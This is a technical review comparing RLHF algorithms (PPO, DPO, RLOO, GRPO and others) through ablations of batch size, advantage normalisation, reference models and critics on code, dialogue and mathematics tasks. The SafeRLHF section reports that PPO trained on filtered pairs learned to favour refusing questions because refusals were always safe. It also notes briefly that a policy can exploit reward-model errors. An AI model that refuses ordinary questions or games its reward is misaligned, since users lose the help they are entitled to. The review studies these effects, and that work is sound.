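| Task | Starting model | PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, conversations with an assistant | Llama 2, 7B | Learned reward model |
| SafeRLHF, questions that may invite unsafe answers | Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7B | Learned reward model |
| APPS, programming problems at three levels | Code Llama, 7B, 13B and 34B | 10 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 |
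| CodeContest, competitive programming | Code Llama, 34B | Test results, as in APPS |

A separate reward model, which took no part in training, scored the HH-RLHF responses. The APPS score is pass@5.

The baseline sampled only 64 responses per batch, left the advantages unnormalised and kept the reference model frozen. It had a separate critic and used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors could add noise but not bias to the advantages. Xu and colleagues then added three changes one after another. The table gives APPS results for the 34B model. Its last row is iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the model itself, labels them with the tests or a reward model, and runs DPO on the resulting pairs.

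| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |

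On introductory problems, the PPO baseline scored less than half as high as the SFT model and also below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score above DPO's, and larger batches raised it above the SFT model's too.

Xu and colleagues call the larger batches the most significant change, although normalisation produced larger gains at all three levels. Either view is defensible, because normalisation mostly repaired damage that the baseline had done, while the other two changes produced most of the improvement over the SFT model. Making the changes in a different order might also have divided the gains differently.

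### Normalising the advantages

Suppose a program earns a reward of 10 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and one program in ten passes. The average reward is then 1 and the standard deviation is 3. If an inaccurate critic predicts 5 for every program, a success has an advantage of 5 and a failure −5, so training pushes the policy strongly away from nine in ten of the programs it writes. After the advantages are normalised, a success has an advantage of 3 and a failure −0.33, whatever constant the critic predicts.

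The constant error would cancel with unlimited samples, but in a batch of 64 with about six successes, much of it remains as noise. This is a likely reason the baseline did so badly. Removing the mean may matter more than fixing the scale, since Adam largely cancels a steady rescaling. However, the ablation did not test the two effects separately.

### Larger batches

The larger batches held 512 responses, which the code split into four minibatches. InstructGPT had used the same batch size two years earlier. Eight times as many independent responses reduce the noise in an average by a factor of about 2.8.

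The difference is larger when success is rare. The SFT model's 3.9% on competition problems corresponds to a success rate of about 0.8% per program, if all the problems are equally hard. At that rate, a batch of 64 contains no successes 60% of the time, compared with 2% for a batch of 512. When every program in a batch fails, the advantages differ only because of the critic's errors and the KL penalty, and normalisation scales these differences up to the same scale as in any other batch. This would explain why the larger batches raised the competition score by 63% and the introductory score by only 11%.

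The 13B model's performance on APPS rose with batch size at every level of difficulty, which makes it less likely that the 34B result was luck. But the ablation doesn't show whether small batches would have worked with a low learning rate, which also averages out noise by taking many small steps instead of a few large ones.

### A reference model that moves

The third change lets the reference model follow the policy slowly, as an exponential moving average of its parameters. After each update,

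$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow d\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,\theta,$$

where $d$ is slightly below 1. If the policy's parameters move a distance $v$ in the same direction at every update, the gap between policy and reference settles at $dv/(1-d)$. With $d = 0.99$, that is $99v$. The gap to a frozen reference would keep growing, so a moving reference turns the KL penalty from a limit on total distance into something closer to a speed limit.

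Xu and colleagues reasoned that a frozen reference would hold the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks. Updating the reference instead added 3.4 points on interview problems, slightly more than using bigger batches did. Removing the KL penalty worked less well than keeping it. In the 13B model, PPO's average APPS score was 13.0% with $\beta = 0$, 14.1% with 0.05, 15.1% with 0.1 and 14.9% with 0.2.

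A moving reference is riskier with a learned reward model. If the policy begins to exploit an error in the reward model, the reference gradually learns the same behaviour, and the KL penalty stops discouraging it. The two failed summarisation runs, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, would have received a smaller penalty with a moving reference. Tests that run the program are harder to exploit, although an incorrect program can still pass incomplete tests.

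### Why dialogue scores hardly moved

On HH-RLHF, even the badly configured PPO baseline scored 0.706, against 0.611 for ordinary DPO and 0.523 for RRHF. The three changes added only 0.012. They plausibly helped less here than in code generation because every dialogue response gets a graded score, so even a small batch carries plenty of information, whereas most programs get zero. The experiments don't isolate this effect.

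Dialogue training was still sensitive to the KL coefficient. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, a drop more than seven times the combined effect of the three changes. A poorly chosen penalty could therefore lose far more than a team would gain by following all the advice about batches and normalisation.

The gap between the methods also looks smaller when judges compare responses directly. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five. Human judges favored PPO over DPO by 45% to 29%, but over iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

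RRHF scored below the SFT model's 0.532. This is weak evidence against RRHF, because the paper's implementation details cover PPO and DPO but give no settings for RRHF.

CodeContest adds a further complication, because the ranking of baseline PPO and the SFT model depends on the number of attempts.

| Version | Solved in 10 attempts | Solved in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.9% | 12.0% |
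| Baseline PPO | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| PPO with all three changes | 6.8% | 21.4% |

The baseline improved the model's chances of solving a problem in a few attempts but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all, as one would expect if the policy had lost variety. The fully tuned version improved on both measures. These percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 117, so the baseline's apparent gain at 10 attempts is an increase from one solved problem to five.

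### Did DPO get the same care?

The DPO runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the best of several batch sizes. Xu and colleagues also varied DPO's $\beta$, but this made little difference, with scores ranging from 0.597 to 0.611 on dialogue and from 12.0% to 12.6% on APPS at 13B. On both tasks, PPO scored higher with its worst $\beta$ than DPO did with its best, so a poor choice of $\beta$ can't explain DPO's lower scores. A search over DPO's learning rate might have helped more, but the paper doesn't describe one.

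The CodeContest result suggests that something went wrong with DPO. After one pass over the data, the DPO model produced meaningless code and solved none of the problems. On the test set, with 1,000 programs sampled and 10 submitted for each problem, the SFT model scored 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. PPO's score was impressive, since the best AlphaCode system, with 41 billion parameters, had reached 16.4%. But DPO training left the model much worse than it started, which makes it no better a baseline than the broken PPO checkpoints of 2023.

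PPO also had more chances than DPO to produce a good checkpoint. On the coding tasks, PPO trained for 16 epochs, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. DPO trained for only one epoch because it was already making the model worse. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how stable PPO was.

The coding rewards are another limitation. Xu and colleagues argue that using known-correct rewards doesn't affect their conclusions, since iterative DPO got its labels from the same tests. Sharing the tests makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but the result is only limited evidence about RLHF, because tuning changed the ranking only where the reward was almost free of error.

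The full recipe also failed to improve the smallest coding model.

| Code Llama | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |

At 7B, PPO scored slightly below the SFT model at all three levels. Scarce rewards may be part of the reason, but they don't seem to be enough to explain it, since the 7B model's SFT scores aren't dramatically lower than the 34B model's. The same settings may suit larger models better. Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every size.

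None of these tables reports variation between seeds. A large effect such as the rise from 18.0% to 38.1% probably doesn't depend on the seed, but the 7B differences and the last 0.002 on dialogue easily could. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds per method and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weight changes, where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction. For models trained to be more helpful, the average similarity was 0.998 with DPO and 0.925 with PPO, so the direction of the changes varied more between PPO runs.

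The paper also trained deliberately unhelpful models and subtracted their weights from those of the helpful ones. The resulting directions had a similarity across seeds of 0.999 when the models were trained with DPO and only 0.257 when they were trained with PPO. Models with different weights can still behave alike, and DPO trains on the same responses whatever the seed, so these figures don't measure differences in quality. But they are a good reason not to trust a small gain reported from a single PPO run.

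### What the counter-example proves

Xu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO can favour responses missing from its training data. Their example has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, but the training data contains only one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
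| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is, so it doesn't restrict where the rest of the probability goes. PPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a finite factor that depends on the reward, so any response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at the optimum.

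Their theorem generalises this. Any policy that PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a reward model with the lowest possible training loss also minimises DPO's loss. But PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss.

The theorem relies on the zero in the table, but a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small. For any policy $\pi$ we can then define the reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. By the algebra behind DPO, $\pi$ is PPO's optimum for that reward, and $\pi$ minimizes DPO's loss exactly when $r$ minimizes the reward model's loss. So with no zeros, the two sets of policies are the same.

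PPO's protection can disappear just as easily. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reward model was not trained on $y_3$ either, and might mistakenly score it one point above $y_1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's optimum would then give $y_3$ more than 99% of the probability.

The example therefore proves that DPO's loss doesn't determine what happens to unseen responses. It doesn't prove that DPO training ends up at a bad solution, or that PPO avoids one. Those are empirical questions, because the answers depend on the path training takes and how networks generalise.

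In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. On APPS at 13B, using the pretrained Code Llama instead of the SFT model as the reference model cut DPO's average score from 12.8% to 0.24%, but PPO's only from 15.1% to 13.8%. This suggests, much more strongly than the theorem does, that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between model and data, at least with these settings.

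### How much does the algorithm matter beside the data?

The SafeRLHF experiments show that changing the data can matter more than changing the algorithm. Each comparison in that dataset records whether each of the two responses is safe. Xu and colleagues trained on all the pairs, then left out pairs with two unsafe responses, and finally left out pairs with two safe responses as well. They measured helpfulness as a reward-model score relative to Beaver, a published model.

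| Pairs used | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe answers | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Without safe–safe pairs either | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

In the first row, PPO clearly wins, although DPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe responses. In the last row, DPO is both safer and more helpful. The pairs left after filtering all contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only that distinction, and PPO training favored refusing to answer because refusals were always safe. The filtering changed PPO's helpfulness by almost 14 points, while the largest gap between PPO and DPO on the same pairs was about 5.

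*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and colleagues, measured the effects of data and algorithm in one project. It compared 14 preference datasets, and changed the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of a response worked best. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter article by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the successive gains for Llama 2 13B, averaged over a suite of benchmarks:

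| Change | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, a better synthetic dataset | a further 2.9 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on the same data | a further 1.2 |

Better data improved performance more than twice as much as switching to PPO did. PPO's gain is still useful, because it came on top of good data and nearly equals DPO's gain with the older dataset. But it is far smaller than the gains on code in the APPS experiments, and well below the advantage of "well more than 5%" that Interconnects reports hearing about privately from people in industry.

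The team had heard two other changes recommended, but neither reliably helped. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised some benchmark scores but not others, and adding more reasoning prompts did not consistently improve results. The PPO models were also too verbose, despite scoring well on a benchmark that corrects for length. The team's PPO code worked less well on other base models than on Llama 2, and needed more tuning for them.

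### When equal search budgets still leave PPO weak

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave every method the same search budget and reached a much less favourable result for PPO. The study compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It tried three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of an algorithm-specific setting for each algorithm. A 7B model judged the trained models' responses to 200 prompts against the SFT model's.

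| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with new samples during training | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

The standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 points, so the gap of roughly 10 points between PPO and DPO is probably more than sampling noise, especially since it appears on both tasks. The judge agreed with the correct answer only about 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty.

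The comparison was still uneven, even though each method had the same number of runs. The third setting varied for GRPO was the number of responses per prompt, which determines how noisy its baseline is. For PPO it was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The search left out batch size, advantage normalisation, the critic's learning rate and the moving reference model. In two of the three experiments, PPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tested, so a lower rate might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on a single algorithm could produce better results than their broad survey.

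*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes a similar problem. Its PPO baseline performed poorly even after a grid search over four learning rates and four penalties for responses that never ended. All 16 combinations used a critic that was only an extra head on the policy and a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the search could not correct a weakness in either. The paper suggests a separate critic and a moving reference model as possible improvements, and refers readers to Xu and colleagues for a working version.

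### Matched comparisons on newer tasks

Recent comparisons find that PPO and GRPO perform similarly when they use the same reward model and PPO's critic works. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains a single model to reproduce the reasoning of several cooperating agents, tested both algorithms with the same fixed reward model, which scores reasoning steps. PPO was more accurate in six of eight settings, but by at most 0.67 points. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, likewise finds that final rewards are often comparable. It also reports that GRPO tends to need fewer updates, while PPO tends to be steadier when rewards are noisy and arrive after many steps.

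Model size can change such rankings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with a shared code base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, came last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with 38.7%, and first at 7 billion with 85.8%. DPO rose from 49.1% to 83.9%. PPO is part of the code base but wasn't included in this comparison, so its place in the ranking is unknown. Still, these results make the difference between PPO's 7B and 34B coding results less surprising.

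Li also found that some of the differences came from answer format. The 3B base model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking program accepted other formats. A bug in how the training code passed on its random seed also made runs with different seeds identical, so repeated runs would have shown no variation, however unstable the method.

Comparing PPO only with its rivals can't show how much room for improvement remains. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. For the policy that maximises the penalised objective, they proved that the gain in average reward is

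$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{opt}}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_{\text{opt}})\big].$$

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy produces the better response 73.1% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.231. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.111 and the reverse divergence is 0.120, which also sum to 0.231. No method can raise the average reward on this prompt by more than 0.231 without exceeding a KL of 0.111 from the reference model.

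Researchers can estimate the limit before any training by sampling from the reference model. On safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and even DPO, which is simpler to train, fell well short.

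## Is the gap due to the optimiser or to fresh samples?

PPO differs from DPO in two ways, and either could explain a win for PPO. PPO has a critic and a clipped ratio, and it trains on responses that the current policy has just written, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set. Xu and colleagues' dialogue scores give a rough idea of how much each difference contributes. Iterative DPO, which trains on new samples but keeps the same loss, closed about 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and tuned PPO.

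### Four combinations, one of them untested

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's update | Untested in these studies | Ordinary PPO |
| A simpler update | DPO, IPO, fine-tuning on the better response | Online DPO, RAFT, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO |

Comparing the cells in the bottom row shows the effect of fresh samples, and comparing those in the right-hand column shows the effect of PPO's update. Most published comparisons of PPO with DPO are between diagonally opposite cells, so they mix the two effects.

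*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) left out PPO on fixed responses because PPO's loss is designed for samples from the current policy. If one sampled a large batch from the SFT model, stored the token probabilities and ran PPO on that batch for thousands of steps, training would tend to stall near the SFT model once the probabilities had moved past the clip range. A poor result would therefore be weak evidence about PPO as people use it.

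### The same loss with fixed and fresh samples

Tang and colleagues filled the bottom row with IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2,$$

where $d(y)$ is again the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. The loss is zero when the gap between the two responses has widened by $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's loss would keep pushing them apart.

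An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs used them to train a second preference model, the same size as the policy, which then ranked two new responses from the current policy for each prompt. Both methods therefore had the same information about the larger model's preferences.

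At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

Weak tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues used one online configuration, with 4,000 steps and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. For the offline runs they tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 steps, and pooled the results. However, they did not equalise compute, and online training needs extra compute to generate responses and train a preference model.

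In their most informative control, they saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 at 32 per step, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. After a full shuffle, the policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. For this loss, then, good responses have to appear in training when the policy is likely to write them, not just somewhere in the dataset.

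The offline win rate also stayed low when the training pairs were written by the final online policy, which was much stronger than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they were close to what the policy could write at the start of training.

Offline training mainly taught the policies to tell good responses from bad. When Tang and colleagues used the policies as classifiers, the offline ones picked the preferred response 60–70% of the time and the online ones less than half the time, yet the online ones wrote better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses, which DPO's loss allows.

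Part of the effect is specific to this kind of loss. With plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses, online training still led on most datasets, but shuffled online data now did about as well. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters.

These experiments did not use PPO, a critic or clipping. They show that a method can get much of the benefit people credit to PPO just by sampling from the current policy.

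### When does freshness matter?

Fresh samples help most when the reference model rarely writes the best responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rewards based on length. One task rewarded the shortest possible response, which the reference model seldom produced. Another rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which it produced often.

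One experiment varied how stale PPO's samples were by drawing between 64 and 256 responses at a time and training on them in minibatches of 64. With 64 responses, every gradient step uses samples from the current policy. With 256, the fourth step uses samples from a policy three updates old. On the shortest-response task, runs with fresher samples learned faster and ended with shorter responses, but on the average-length task, staleness made almost no difference.

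A third task also rewarded short responses, but its reward model was trained on comparisons in which 95% of the responses had been truncated, so they differed from the policy's own. Fresh samples mattered even more in this task. The same pattern appeared when Tajwar and colleagues tested REINFORCE and a reward-weighted form of fine-tuning on a 1.4-billion-parameter model with AlpacaFarm preferences.

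Reusing samples did little harm to PPO on the shortest-response task, where eight passes over each batch gave about the same result as one. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with two passes but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipped ratio, which corrects for old samples by dropping the most outdated ones from the gradient. This is evidence that the clipped ratio is useful, but mainly to a team that wants to reuse its samples.

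### Online DPO against PPO

Online DPO samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model and applies DPO's loss to a better and a worse one. PPO also uses fresh samples, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of their different updates.

In Tajwar and colleagues' tests, online DPO learned faster than PPO and reached a better result on both tasks that rewarded short responses. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well. Length is a narrow test, and Tajwar and colleagues warn that online DPO won't always do best, but Spangher and colleagues' larger search supports these results.

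Xu and colleagues found the opposite, as did a later mathematics comparison described below. Both used iterative DPO, which refreshes its samples in rounds instead of at every step, so some of PPO's lead in those tests may still come from fresher samples.

### Leaving one sample out

REINFORCE treats the whole response as a single action and updates the policy in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

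where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise. PPO's critic provides such a baseline at every token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested two cheaper ones. The first is the average of all past rewards. The other, called REINFORCE leave-one-out or RLOO, draws $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

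$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of all $k$ rewards. Suppose four responses have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
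| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |

A response's baseline excludes that response's own reward, so subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. Including that reward, as GRPO does, only makes the advantages smaller, here by a quarter. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 1.22 in this group, which also changes how much each prompt counts.

With two responses, RLOO raises the log-probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards, so it is closely related to online DPO.

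### How Ahmadian and colleagues tuned PPO

The experiments used Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), and both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH). GPT-4 compared the models' responses with reference responses on 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
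| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. But the PPO run on Llama looks broken, because its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples.

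Most of PPO's deficit probably comes from setting $\lambda$ below 1, as in the long-reasoning collapses. The row for vanilla policy gradient supports this, because that method keeps PPO's critic and token-level updates but sets $\lambda = 1$ and removes the clip and the ratio. Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing the clip made no meaningful difference to the reward, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and lower at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

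If so, vanilla policy gradient is close to what PPO would have scored with its best tested $\lambda$. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline beats vanilla policy gradient by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so these results are weak evidence that REINFORCE is better, but good evidence that the critic added little.

The rest of the search was small. Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO, and also $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for RLOO and RAFT. Every method ended up at $10^{-6}$, so the extra rate gave RLOO no advantage. Since $10^{-6}$ was the lowest rate tested, PPO might have done better with a lower one. All methods used the same KL coefficient, 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. The training details describe no search over the critic's learning rate and no critic warm-up.

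RLOO also had more samples to learn from, because it draws $k$ responses per prompt. With four samples, it beat REINFORCE by 7.2 points on summaries, but that lead reflects both a better baseline and more data. RAFT is a fairer comparison because it used the same number of samples as RLOO. RLOO beat it in all six pairings, by 0.8 to 9.9 points, probably because RAFT discards every response except the best.

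Ahmadian and colleagues argue that noise is a smaller problem in RLHF than in robotics because the SFT model gives most tokens very little probability. After the first token, the Llama SFT model put about 60% of the probability on one token and over 90% on the top 16. This is a good reason to expect simple baselines to work on short responses, but noise can still build up over thousands of tokens.

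### Rejection sampling on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison to mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its version of RAFT samples four responses per problem and fine-tunes on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, but still has no critic and trains only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

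| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | Not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on Qwen, and RAFT++ beat PPO on both models. Adding the ratio and clip together raised scores by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama, but adding the ratio without the clip did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping is rare but prevents a few very large updates. Ahmadian and colleagues found a different result on dialogue, so whether a team can drop the clip seems to depend on the task and how often the team reuses samples.

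Training on wrong answers helped later in the run. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clip limit kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++.

Xiong and colleagues also tried to explain why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE. Removing problems that the policy always got wrong helped REINFORCE most, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. They concluded that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores such problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group mean also gives those problems zero advantage, yet subtracting the mean alone did not improve the reward.

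PPO's 3.8-point deficit against GRPO on Qwen is hard to interpret because it could come from a bad critic. The paper reports fully tuning every algorithm, but the settings it names are batch size, minibatch size and the policy's learning rate, none of which would fix a bad critic.

### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

By 2025 the main alternative to PPO was GRPO, and the main question was whether a critic is worth training. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that an accurate critic is hard to train when the only reward is a right-or-wrong score at the end. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) lists lower resource use and one fewer unstable network as benefits of omitting the critic.

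Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, isolated the effect of the critic by giving both methods the same policy loss and changing only how each computed advantages. They also varied the batch size, which earlier comparisons had usually held fixed.

Their explanation is that a critic makes the gradient less noisy but may point it slightly the wrong way. Larger batches remove noise but can't correct the direction. They measure how well a batch's gradient agrees with the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is about

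$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach.

Suppose $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$ with a critic, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$ with GRPO. With 100 responses, the cosine is 0.33 with the critic and 0.16 with GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.78 and 0.85, respectively. GRPO's cosine becomes higher than the critic's at about 5,700 responses.

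This formula closely predicted the measured cosines in simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. In one task, GRPO's noise $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as the number of actions grew from 5 to 200. GRPO therefore needs larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

Setting $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, gave almost the same scores as making the lightest use of its intermediate predictions. In these tasks, the critic seems to help mostly by providing a good baseline, and little by evaluating individual steps.

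### Short preference tasks

On summaries and short dialogues, the evidence favours leaving the critic out. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a moving average of past rewards did as well as a trained critic, and that comparing two or four responses did better. GRPO also outperformed PPO in Spangher and colleagues' search, which is consistent with this. Removing the critic also saves the memory and computation of a network that may be as large as the policy.

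No experiment here compared a well-trained critic with a leave-one-out baseline at the same number of samples, so a good critic might still perform slightly better. The improvement would have to be large enough to justify the extra tuning.

### Mathematical reasoning

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens and three seeds per setting. With batches of 4 or 16 responses, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points. With batches of 1,024 or 4,096 responses, GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on the critic's intermediate predictions and tied with the other two.

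Most teams use hundreds or thousands of responses per batch, so a critic is unlikely to be worth using for answers of this length. GRPO reached its best average with 1,024 responses per batch, and that run used less computation than any run with a larger batch. PPO also benefited from a critic that was pretrained and given the reference answer and a solution, which many teams would not provide.

The evidence is more mixed for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. An ordinary critic collapsed in Yuan and colleagues' long-reasoning runs, but *VAPO*, which uses a repaired critic, scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, ten points above the critic-free *DAPO*. A critic can therefore work on long reasoning, but the two recipes differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gap is due to the critic.

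### Multi-step agents

The strongest case for using a critic comes from training agents, because each attempt takes a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to work in a terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Both PPO versions beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another with batches of 2,048.

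GRPO compares attempts at the same task. It made 16 attempts at each, so a batch of 128 attempts covered only eight tasks. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts fail and provide no learning signal. A critic needs only one attempt per task, so the same batch can cover up to 128 tasks.

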